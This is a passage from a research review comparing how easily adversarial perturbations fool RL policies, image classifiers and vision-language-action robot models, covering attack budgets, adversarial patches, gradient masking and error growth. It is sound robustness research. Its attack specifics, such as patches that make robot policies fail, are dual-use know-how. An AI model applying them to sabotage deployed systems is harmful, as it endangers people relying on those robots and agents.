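Poor attack settings can still make a classifier look robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defended CIFAR-10 classifier with a reported accuracy of 48% at ε = 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeated attempts with a second method cut it to zero. Better tuning was enough because the attack already had the right objective. By contrast, even a perfectly tuned MinBest would send the policy through the wrong door in the example above.

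### Attacks on a few frames or a few pixels

An attacker can also damage a policy without perturbing most of its inputs. In Kos and Song's Pong experiments, using FGSM on every tenth frame (125 frames per game) did little damage. They did much more damage with about 120 frames per game by perturbing a frame only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, which happens when it is close to scoring.

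They also computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Neighbouring frames are so similar that an effective attack on a policy can need only a tenth of the computation.

Qu and colleagues had no access to the policy's gradients and changed at most ten pixels per frame, using a search that keeps and recombines the best attempts. They attacked frames in which the policy was confident because, in Pong, the ball tends to be near the paddle in those frames. Changing one pixel in each attacked frame more than halved the Breakout scores of all four policies they tested, each trained with a different algorithm. The DQN's score fell from 224 to 13.7 when they changed one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535.

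The pixel could take any brightness, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for a budget of 0.001. *PDPGD* reports a more comparable result for classifiers. When its attack limits the number of altered pixels instead of the size of the change, altering an average of 2.9 pixels is enough to change the classifier's label for a CIFAR-10 image. By this measure the classifier is fragile too, and the gap between agent and classifier is much less obvious than at small ε. The two results can't be compared exactly, because the Breakout figure is a loss of score and the CIFAR-10 figure is the number of pixels needed to change one label.

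### Benchmarks from 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover newer agents and more tasks, but neither includes a classifier. Mohan and colleagues tested six agents on LunarLander and a motorway-driving simulation, with budgets of up to 0.05. On their scale, 1 means no loss. The DQN that played LunarLander scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD, so PGD, usually the stronger attack against classifiers, did less damage. An agent trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.97 under FGSM and 0.59 under PGD.

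The task mattered even more. No undefended agent scored below 0.96 on the motorway. One agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, including defences that badly distorted another agent's inputs. Its actions may hardly depend on what it observes, in which case the score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks if it had to react to traffic.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues tested four agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change. The agents controlled simulated robots and other bodies from camera images in 20 tasks. Without an attack, the most robust agent averaged 0.93 of the maximum score on ten control tasks. Across the range of perturbation budgets, it averaged 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under each of five attacks.

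Of the five attacks, one changed the agent's action probabilities, as MaxDiff does, another made them more random, a third lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward, and two disturbed its world model. Across 80 pairings of agent and task, the attack on estimated reward was strongest in 32, and the attack that changed the action probabilities was strongest in only 12. Testing only the attack that changed the action probabilities would therefore usually miss the strongest attack, though the difference in strength was often small. For the most robust agent on the control tasks, the two attacks averaged 0.350 and 0.351.

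That difference is much smaller than the one between MinBest and PA-AD in BankHeist. But all five attacks in *ARB4WM* work one step at a time and none learns from the return, so an attacker that plans ahead might do more damage.

The results also depend on how often the attacker acts. On four of the control tasks, the most robust agent averaged 0.58 across noise and the five attacks when they altered every frame, 0.77 when they altered every second frame, and 0.94 when they altered every fourth.

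Those tests used large budgets of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Even the smallest is more than three times the 3/255 budget that reduced the CIFAR-10 network to 6.1% accuracy, yet the world-model agents still earned part of their score. This could mean that they are less fragile than the Atari DQNs, or only that the control tasks give points for clumsy movement.

### Differences between the studies

Putting these results side by side leaves at least four differences unresolved, and they don't all favour the same side.

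An Atari policy's input contains about nine times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker with the same ε can change more numbers, which makes the policy look more fragile. ImageNet photos are usually larger than either, which may partly explain why the Restricted ImageNet classifier was easier to fool. LunarLander has only eight inputs, some of them speeds and angles, so ε = 0.05 there can't be converted to brightness levels.

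Some of the difference in fragility could come from the Atari policies' smaller networks. Huang and colleagues' comparison between training algorithms avoids this problem but covers only Atari policies.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 100 restarts of a 500-step attack, while most of the Atari figures come from one or a few gradient steps. A more thorough search at each frame would probably lower the policies' scores further. But PA-AD learns its strategy over millions of frames of play, and no classifier in these studies faced an attacker that learned this way.

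A game score depends on the game as well as the network. The BankHeist agent's score could have dropped from 1,228 to 436 because its actions change easily, because a few changed actions greatly reduce the score in that game, or both.

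## Controlled comparisons that change the training method or the task

Few experiments change only the training method or only the task. The only direct comparison of a policy with a classifier found a large gap in how easily single decisions change, but the two networks differed in training, task and probably the number of inputs. Other experiments suggest that learning from rewards doesn't by itself make an image classifier more fragile. They also show that a network can play the same Atari games as a DQN and be far less fragile.

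### A Pong DQN and a CIFAR-10 classifier

As described earlier, Sun and colleagues' 100-step targeted attack with ε = 0.005 succeeded every time on a Pong DQN and 15% of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a similar architecture. For each input, they picked the target at random from the outputs the network hadn't chosen. They scaled both networks' inputs by dividing pixel values by 255.

The gap appears in single decisions, so compounding error can't explain it. Several other differences between the two networks might, and they are harder to rule out because the test covers only one game, one image set and one perturbation budget.

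One difference is the number of outputs. Pong has six actions in Sun and colleagues' usual Atari set-up, so the attacker's target has to overtake five others, compared with nine on CIFAR-10. An attack that produced wrong outputs at random would hit its target 20% of the time in Pong and 11% on CIFAR-10. Pong's six actions have only three different effects, as Kos and Song noted, so about one in five random targets has the same effect as the action it replaces. But the attack on the DQN never failed, so it must also have reached targets with different effects.

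The images are also very different. A Pong frame shows a few small shapes on a flat background, and a policy that plays well has to respond strongly to the handful of pixels that make up the ball. A truck fills much of a CIFAR-10 image, so a classifier can use evidence from all over the picture. The game may therefore require some of the DQN's sensitivity. A classifier trained to report the ball's position might be just as sensitive, but none of these studies tested one.

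### Why the number of inputs matters

Sun and colleagues normally give their Atari policies four stacked frames, so the DQN probably received 28,224 numbers per decision, about nine times the classifier's 3,072. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the largest shift in the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so it would be about nine times as large for the DQN if both networks had weights of the same average size.

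In practice, weights are usually smaller when there are more inputs. Before training, programmers commonly draw them at random with a variance of about 1/n, which keeps the spread of the output the same for any n. The average weight then has a size of about 0.8/√n, and the largest possible shift is

$$\varepsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

With ε = 0.005, this gives:

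| Input | Numbers (n) | Typical shift from random changes of ±ε | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| One Pong frame | 7,056 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| Four Pong frames | 28,224 | 0.005 | 0.67 |

So the attacker's advantage on four Pong frames is about threefold, while the extra inputs do not make random noise more effective. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same √n growth holds for many deep networks at the start of training.

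They also enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network with the same number of parameters at each size. The larger images contain no new information, and accuracy didn't change. But the loss became more sensitive to the input roughly in proportion to √n, and perturbations of 0.0008 per pixel changed more of the networks' predictions. Results were similar for real photographs at different resolutions. Training on perturbed images weakened the effect.

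By this rule, ε = 0.005 on four Pong frames corresponds to about 0.015 on a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly four brightness levels. The damage from a perturbation of that size depends on the classifier. Zou and colleagues' ordinary six-layer network kept 48% accuracy at four levels, down from 91% on clean images, whereas the network in *PDPGD* kept only 6% at three levels. Both figures come from untargeted attacks, which succeed more easily than targeted ones. Still, an attack with a budget adjusted for input size would probably fool the classifier much more than 15% of the time, so the number of inputs could explain a good part of the gap.

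It probably doesn't explain all of the fragility of DQNs. According to Sun and colleagues, the robust DQNs of Zhang and colleagues received a single frame and chose between four actions in Pong. If the undefended DQNs in that work had the same set-up, they had only 2.3 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 classifier. They still fell to the minimum score at ε = 1/255, which by the √n rule is like 1.5 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. (This is a loss of score, so some of it may be due to the game.)

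An easy, direct check would be to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images to 97 by 97 pixels, which would give the classifier 28,227 input values, almost exactly as many as the DQN has. Repeating the attack would then show how much of the gap remains.

### Image classifiers that learn from rewards

Zou and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the training. In the reinforcement-learning version, the network guesses a label for each training image. A right guess earns a reward of 1, and training makes that label more likely, while a wrong guess earns 0 and leaves the network unchanged. Half the time, the guess is a label picked at random.

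This is closer to supervised learning than it sounds. Each update pushes the network towards the right label just as cross-entropy does, but updates happen only after right guesses. With ten labels, the chance of a right guess is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5\,p = 0.05 + 0.5\,p$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. On average, then, the method is cross-entropy with unequal weights, in which an image the network is sure about counts up to eleven times as much as one it gets badly wrong. The network never estimates action values, so the experiment can't test the argument that DQNs are fragile because their actions are nearly tied.

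The two versions of the six-layer network had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget of 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, 8 brightness levels per pixel | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| APGD, which adjusts its own step size | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD perturbations made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

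The large advantage appears under only one of the five attacks. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy under that attack also rose on two harder image sets, from 3% to 13% on one and from 6% to 18% on the other.

Zou and colleagues traced the advantage to the gradients that PGD follows. On the supervised network, the gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). On the reinforcement-learning network it was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the one before. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3. Only 24 steps in the same direction would use up the budget of 7.0, whereas 250 steps, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, would move the image only about 4.7 (0.3 × √250). Zou and colleagues also stress that the gradients were smaller on the reinforcement-learning network,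 but their version of PGD rescales every step to the same length, so the unstable direction probably matters more.

The 56% accuracy overstates the reinforcement-learning network's robustness. Perturbations computed on the supervised network, within the same budget, cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8%, and those computed on a smaller, four-layer supervised network cut it to 13%. The perturbations that PGD found on the reinforcement-learning network left the supervised network with 48% accuracy, so they were weak against both networks. Damaging inputs exist for both networks, and reward training only made them harder to find by following the gradient.

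This problem, called gradient masking, has misled researchers before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine published defences for classifiers depended on gradients that standard attacks couldn't use. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They list several warning signs of gradient masking, and Zou and colleagues' network shows at least two. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, but the borrowed perturbations did far better than the full-access attack. A larger budget should also do clearly more damage, but quadrupling the Euclidean budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the network's accuracy only from 71% to 69%.

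A network with none of these signs may still have masked gradients, so *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against using the list as a conclusive test.

Zou and colleagues also trained the reinforcement-learning network for longer, with 2,000 passes through the data compared with 100 for the supervised network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the point of lowest test loss makes ordinary classifiers more vulnerable, so the extra passes may have made the reinforcement-learning network more vulnerable too. Without a supervised network trained for 2,000 passes, we can't tell whether the rewards or the longer training produced the erratic gradients.

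The supervised version of a larger network, ResNet-18, kept 46% accuracy under the same PGD attack that left the six-layer network with 5%. This would support Sun and colleagues' suggestion that policies are fragile partly because their networks are small, but the attack may also be failing on ResNet-18. A Euclidean budget of 7.0, spread evenly, allows a change of about 32 brightness levels in every number, and an ordinary classifier is unlikely to withstand that when the one in *PDPGD* mostly fails at three levels. The reinforcement-learning version kept 75%, but when both versions started from pretrained weights, it did slightly worse than the supervised one (65% against 68%).

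Learning from rewards did improve robustness when Zou and colleagues added perturbed images to the training. The reinforcement-learning network kept 36% accuracy under APGD, compared with 25% for the supervised network. Under Square Attack, which doesn't depend on gradients, the accuracies were 32% and 20%. None of these results suggests that learning from rewards makes a classifier more fragile.

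### Networks that copy a DQN's actions

Researchers have changed the training method for sequential tasks by having one network, the student, learn to copy another's actions. They train the student as an image classifier, with each frame as the input and the other network's preferred action as the label. The student then plays the same game, with the same inputs and number of steps.

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the two networks side by side, with the same architecture. The first learns action values in the usual way. The student plays the game and learns to pick the first network's preferred action even after a one-step attack with ε = 0.004 has altered the frames. Only the student trains on altered frames, because using them to train a Q-network directly severely damages its play. Fischer and colleagues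 then compared the student with a separate, ordinary DQN under a four-step PGD attack with the same budget. The scores are averages over 15 games:

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

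The DQN lost nearly all of its score in all five games, while the student lost little in most of them. So neither the length of these games nor the 28,224 inputs is enough to make a policy collapse at this budget. The student's robustness came with a lower clean score than the DQN's in four games, and in BankHeist it was only half the DQN's.

Fischer and colleagues also trained a version of the student with provable bounds. Its action was guaranteed to stay the same for changes of up to 1.1 to 2.0 brightness levels on average, depending on the game. For the DQN, the provable limit was practically zero, but this is only weak evidence of fragility because such bounds are often loose. The student trained with provable bounds also played worse, averaging only 5.1 points in Pong.

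However, the student differs from the DQN in two ways. It learns which action is best instead of the value of each action, and it trains on perturbed frames. Fischer and colleagues say that copying alone does not protect against perturbations, but their score tables compare only the DQN and the robust student. Testing a student trained only on clean frames would show how much each change contributes.

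Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) come closer to this in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* by leaving out the perturbed frames. They recorded 100,000 frames with the action outputs of a trained teacher, an improved DQN called Rainbow. They then trained a student to give the teacher's action a high probability and spread the rest evenly over the other actions, which widens the gap between the two most probable actions. A second term in the training loss penalises steep gradients with respect to the input.

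With ε = 1/255, PGD reduced the teacher's scores to nearly 0 in Freeway and RoadRunner and to −21 in Pong. Under 50-step PGD with ε = 3/255, the student still scored 32.8 in Freeway (33.9 without an attack), 17.1 in Pong (20.7) and 30,622 in RoadRunner (29,252). The student learned entirely from the teacher's choices, so the actions the teacher prefers on clean frames can't be what makes it fragile.

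These results fit the view that robustness depends on the size of the gap relative to the steepness of the outputs. Widening the gap alone doesn't seem to be enough. In RoadRunner, Qu and colleagues tried six weights for the gradient penalty, and only one produced a student that was consistently robust under all four PGD attacks.

However, the penalty could also mask the gradients. All three kinds of attack in the study (PGD, FGSM and JSMA) use the student's own gradients, which the penalty is designed to make small. Qu and colleagues argue that widening the gap reduces this risk. Given Zou and colleagues' results, a better check would be to compute perturbations on the teacher and apply them to the student. The teacher and student also have different architectures, so they differ in more than training method.

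### Which combinations lack a matched test

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) attacks several kinds of cloned policy by adding the same perturbation, called a universal perturbation, to every observation. The study covers only imitation learning and has no matching policies trained with rewards.

The studies then fall into four groups:

| | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
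|---|---|---|
| One-step task | Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier (15% of targeted attacks succeed); Zou and colleagues' supervised classifiers | Zou and colleagues' reward-trained classifiers (56% accuracy under PGD, 8% with borrowed perturbations) |
| Sequential task | The students of Fischer and colleagues and Qu and colleagues; the cloned policies in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* | Sun and colleagues' Pong DQN (100% of targeted attacks succeed); Huang and colleagues' Atari policies |

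Only the one-step row has a matched pair, in which Zou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same images in two ways. In the sequential row, the students and the DQNs played the same games, but the students also had a robust training objective. Neither column has a matched pair, because none of these studies used the same method to train networks on both a one-step and a sequential task. Sun and colleagues compared the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, which differ in both task and training method, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

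The most useful addition would be an ordinary student network with the DQN's architecture, trained with plain cross-entropy to copy the DQN's actions, without perturbed frames or a gradient penalty. It should learn from frames of the DQN's own games, because the two networks could otherwise differ in what they had seen. Huang and colleagues point out that supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning gathers its examples during training. If Sun and colleagues' attack rarely succeeded on this student, the DQN's training loss would be the likely cause of the DQN's fragility. If the attack succeeded as often as on the DQN, the cause would more likely be the game's images or the number of inputs.

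Training a network to estimate action values on CIFAR-10 would fill another gap, but the near-tie argument doesn't predict that the network would be fragile. If the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, and there are no later steps, the true action values are also 1 and 0, so the top two actions are never nearly tied. Near-ties arise in sequential tasks because a policy can often correct a wrong action later. The argument therefore attributes fragility to the combination of value learning and a sequential task, and it isn't contradicted by the lack of extra fragility in Zou and colleagues' reward-trained classifiers.

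## What happens after a perturbation in simulated control and robot tasks

After one small disturbance, a policy may return to the path it would have followed or move further and further from it. Measurements in simulated control tasks show both outcomes, depending on the task and the training algorithm. Attacks on robot policies provide less evidence on this point because most of them alter every input until the run ends.

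### How fast two runs separate

Suppose the same policy controls two copies of an environment, and the starting states differ by a tiny distance d₀. If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, the distance after t steps is at first roughly

$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which two nearly identical runs separate. With λ = 0.1 per step, a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 92 steps, because ln(10,000)/0.1 ≈ 92. With λ = −0.1, the difference shrinks 10,000-fold over the same 92 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats 1/λ, which is ten steps when λ = 0.1, as the horizon beyond which state predictions become practically meaningless.

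The exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which a difference grows or shrinks at each step. The 5% growth per step in Simchowitz and colleagues' constructed tasks corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05.

A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state, and the largest determines whether runs that start close together separate. If the largest is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, the system is chaotic. Two such runs then separate exponentially at first but stay within a limited region, because quantities such as a walking robot's joint angles can only vary so far.

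Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for three training algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. Two, SAC and TD3, are standard methods for continuous actions. The third, Dreamer V3, learns a world model and trains its policy on predicted runs. For each algorithm and task, they trained three policies with different random seeds and tested each from 20 starting states. They shifted the state by 0.0001 and followed the shifted and unshifted runs for 1,000 steps, scaling the difference between them back down every ten steps so that its growth never levelled off.

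In the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so the effect of the shift faded. These tasks are moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up, and all three reward the policy for holding a fixed position. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in these tasks. All three algorithms produced chaos in the other four tasks, which are making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run and making a "cheetah" run. In one example, changing the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made runs of an SAC policy diverge noticeably after about 50 steps.

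The exponent was zero in every task when the controller took no actions, so the chaos came from the learned policies acting on the environment. This baseline is less informative for walking, since a walker that does nothing presumably falls over. The standing task is better evidence because a body can stand without moving, yet all three algorithms made it chaotic.

Young and Pugeault changed the true state once, and the policy then observed the new state accurately. An attack on the observation leaves the true state unchanged at first, but a single false observation would have a similar aftermath. The policy would take a slightly wrong action, which would shift the true state, and the perturbed and unperturbed runs would then separate. The exponent describes this later separation, but not how far the first wrong action moves the system. A classifier has no comparable exponent because it acts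 only once.

### Chaotic movement with a high return

A policy can follow a chaotic path and still earn a high return. Dreamer V3 earned 973 of a possible 1,000 points in the standing task, where its exponent was largest (0.169). Two walkers can also be completely out of step and cover the same distance.

Young and Pugeault therefore computed a separate exponent for the sequence of rewards. In the three simple tasks, it was negative for all three algorithms, including Dreamer V3, so the rewards converged even where the states did not. In the walking and running tasks, it was positive. When they shifted an SAC walker's starting state by different amounts in one direction, its total reward varied widely, although the policy did well on average. An attacker could look for the rare shifts that lead to a bad run, but Young and Pugeault didn't test this.

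Discounting limits the effect on return only if the runs separate slowly enough. With λ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.0001, the runs are far apart after 92 steps. At γ = 0.99, later rewards still carry 40% of the total weight. A shift 10,000 times smaller delays the separation to 184 steps, after which the remaining rewards carry 16% of the weight. Discounting outweighs the growth only if λ is below −ln γ, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Young and Pugeault cite this threshold from work on small changes to a policy's weights, but the same calculation applies to small changes of state. Dreamer V3's average exponent was above 0.01 in all seven tasks, so the theory doesn't rule out a large change in return after a tiny disturbance. Whether one occurs depends on the rewards along the new path.

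### A training penalty on divergence

Young and Pugeault also tried to train the chaos away. Dreamer V3's world model is random, so it can predict several plausible futures from one starting point. They generated three such futures during training and penalised the policy for the variance between them, which favours behaviour with a predictable outcome. These are the averages over three trained policies:

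| Task | Exponent, ordinary | Exponent, penalised | Return, ordinary | Return, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

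The exponent fell in six tasks, but only the point mass became stable. In the standing task, a difference of 0.0001 would now take 141 steps to grow to 1, up from 55. In the walking task, the same growth would take 66 steps, up from 57. The exponent rose in the swing-up task.

They then added random noise to every observation. The penalised policies did better than ordinary Dreamer V3 in four of six tasks, but the exponents don't predict which four. Returns under noise improved in the swing-up task, where the exponent had risen, and barely changed in the standing task, where it had fallen most. The penalty may help for some reason other than slower divergence, or the exponent may be a poor predictor of performance under noise that continues throughout a run. The test didn't include adversarial perturbations.

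A later method, *GIFT* (2026), fine-tunes policies for stability and reduces the largest exponent about tenfold for both SAC and PPO, another common algorithm. With an exponent of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 0.0001 difference would take about 920 steps to grow to 1. After an initial change of 0.0001 in a humanoid walking task, runs of the ordinary SAC policy moved far apart, while runs of the fine-tuned policy stayed close together.

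### Growing errors and repeated errors

Attacks on robot policies usually perturb every observation. If the robot ends up far from its intended path, an early error may have grown, or the perturbation may simply have pushed the robot the wrong way at every step. In a simple model, x is the distance from the clean path and each perturbed input adds a push of 1:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\, x_t + 1$$

When the attack stops, the push disappears and only the factor ρ remains.

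| Factor ρ | Distance after 20 perturbed steps | Distance after 20 further clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 57 | 385 |

The distance grows in all three cases while the attack continues, even when the system corrects its errors (ρ = 0.9). The clearest way to tell the cases apart is to remove the perturbation partway through and see whether the robot returns to its course, stays off it or drifts further. Comparing the actions for clean and perturbed images of the same physical state is also a useful control, because it shows how much of the change comes directly from the attack.

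*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) alters the memory of policies that have one at a single step, leaving the environment and observations otherwise unchanged. In two video games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the memory could take a long time to approach a stable pattern again. An error can therefore last well beyond the perturbation without growing indefinitely.

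### Cloned policies under one fixed perturbation

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* compares five types of cloned policy, all trained by supervised learning, on three simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin, and fitting a square nut onto a rod. The perturbation is one fixed pattern for each camera, with ε = 0.0625, or 16 brightness levels. Each entry gives the success rate in per cent on clean images, under random noise and under attack:

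| Method | Cube | Can | Square nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural cloning | 97 / 100 / 7 | 76 / 72 / 0 | 50 / 64 / 0 |
| LSTM-GMM, which has a memory | 95 / 41 / 0 | 90 / 83 / 5 | 51 / 41 / 0 |
| Implicit cloning, which scores candidate actions | 76 / 76 / 69 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Diffusion Policy, which refines random actions step by step | 100 / 100 / 47 | 97 / 99 / 0 | 96 / 96 / 1 |
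| VQ-BET, which picks from learned action codes | 100 / 100 / 41 | 97 / 93 / 1 | 59 / 68 / 2 |

(The noise results come from a separate set of runs, so some are higher than the clean ones.)

Most of the policies tolerated random noise but failed under attack, so a policy can be fragile without learning from rewards. Implicit cloning looks robust on the cube, but it could hardly do the other two tasks even without an attack. Robustness also depended on the task. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 47% of attacked runs with the cube and in 1% with the nut, which needs much more precise movements.

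These results don't show that cloned policies are more fragile than classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *PDPGD* failed on most images with perturbations of only three brightness levels, while the attack on the policies used 16. But the classifier attack could compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas the policy attack needed one pattern per camera that worked for the whole robot run.

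These results also don't show that errors compounded. A fixed pattern could push the arm in a similar direction at every step, and a bias of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm after 50 steps even if no error makes the next one worse. Removing the pattern after the first few steps would test whether errors compound.

### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on models that process images and text. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the yellow duck", and output movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

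Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, placed a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224 pixels and compared it with a patch of random noise. They attacked OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π₀, a model from a different family. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, attacked world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. They altered every pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels and searched for a new perturbation each time the model planned its next actions. The averages on LIBERO were:

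| Model | Change to the images | Clean success | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Patch | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Patch on each camera | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| π₀ | Patch on each camera | 85% | 81% | 54% |
| Joint world-action model | 8 levels per pixel | 98% | 71% | 62% |
| IDM world-action model | 8 levels per pixel | 98% | 75% | 66% |

For the two world-action models, random noise alone caused nearly three quarters of the drop in success. The attack used only 16 trial perturbations per decision and no gradients, so it was probably far from the worst case. A single perturbation computed with gradients at the start of each run lowered success further, to 49% and 53%.

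At about 1.3 brightness levels, both world-action models still had 97% success under a variant of the search attack. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *PDPGD* dropped to 55.5% accuracy at one level, although under a much more thorough attack. These robot policies therefore don't collapse under tiny perturbations as Atari DQNs typically do, but a gradient attack with equally small perturbations would be a fairer test. At about 25 levels, neither model completed any tasks.

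The type of noise matters too. Yan, Xie and colleagues (*When Alignment Fails*, 2025) found that OpenVLA failed in 48% of runs with ordinary Gaussian noise, 85% with isolated black and white pixels, and 100% with a patch on the robot's arm. They ran only five trials per task and didn't report a failure rate without noise alongside these results, so it is unclear how many of the failures the noise caused.

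Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, propose that patches work so well because some of them produce internal features that resemble a robot arm, which makes the model act as if the arm were somewhere else. Adding a picture of a second arm reduced OpenVLA's success to between 1% and 7%, depending on the group of tasks. On a real robot, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials and 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch. A defence that compares the arm's apparent position with its joint sensors, then masks the suspicious part of the image, raised success with the patch to 16 of 20.

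A false arm that stays in view would mislead the model at every decision. This could explain why the model repeatedly produces incorrect actions, as Xu and colleagues describe, even if its errors don't compound. The defence's success doesn't show whether they compound, because masking the patch prevents errors and so doesn't test whether the robot can recover from them.

### Why patches and camera changes have no pixel budget

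The patch in Xu and colleagues' experiments covers only 5% of the image, but its pixels may take any value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this requires a budget of ε = 1, which would let an attacker replace the whole image if it applied to every pixel. An ε of 1 therefore greatly overstates the size of the patch, but a smaller ε would not allow its pixels to take any value. A fair comparison would test a classifier on patches that cover the same share of the image.

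Camera changes are even harder to compare. When *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the main camera, average success across ten models fell from 91% to 28%. A small camera movement can change many pixels by large amounts, especially along the edges of objects, even though a person sees the same scene. Moving the camera also changes the robot's task. A classifier's correct label for a truck stays the same from a new angle, but an object on the left of the new image may need a different arm movement from an object on the left of the old one.

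A second camera can make up for much of the information lost from the first. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models that also used a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs, whereas a classifier given only a black image has no information for choosing a label.

### Drift during attacked runs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, added noise directly to the robot's actions. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range reduced π₀'s success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. π₀ tolerated noise in its inputs better. They attribute the sharp drop to errors that grow with the square of the run length, as in the quadratic bound for imitation learning. But they added noise throughout the run and didn't compare it with a single noisy action. The tasks may simply require more precision than the noise allowed.

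During attacked runs, Li and colleagues compared the actions the model chose for the clean and attacked images each time it planned, then added up the differences. The total was substantially larger in failed runs than in successful ones. In one example, the robot began sensibly, then drifted, knocked over some objects and failed to grasp the second object it needed.

This is evidence that failures often come from many altered actions instead of one disastrous choice, but not that the errors compound. The attack was renewed at every decision, so the total shift would keep rising even if each shift were the same size. Failed runs can also last longer than successful ones, which end when the robot finishes, so the totals are comparable only at the same step. Evidence of compounding would require the robot to keep moving away from the clean path after the attack stopped.

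*TAPDreamer* (2026), which attacks world-action models with patches, includes both of the controls described above. It compares actions for clean and patched images in the same physical state, and finds that the patch changes them immediately, before the runs diverge. It also removes the patch partway through. Some tasks still succeed after 20 rounds of planning with the patch in view, but the failure rate stays high when the patch is never removed. So at least some of the damage depends on the patch staying in view, and the policy can sometimes correct its earlier errors. Where it can't, the cause could be growing error or a single irreversible event, such as a dropped object. Recording the robot's distance from the clean path after the patch is removed would help separate the two.

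*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a different control, perturbing the image, the model's written reasoning or the final action separately. This can show which part of a model amplifies a perturbation, but showing whether errors grow over time would also require a one-off disturbance.

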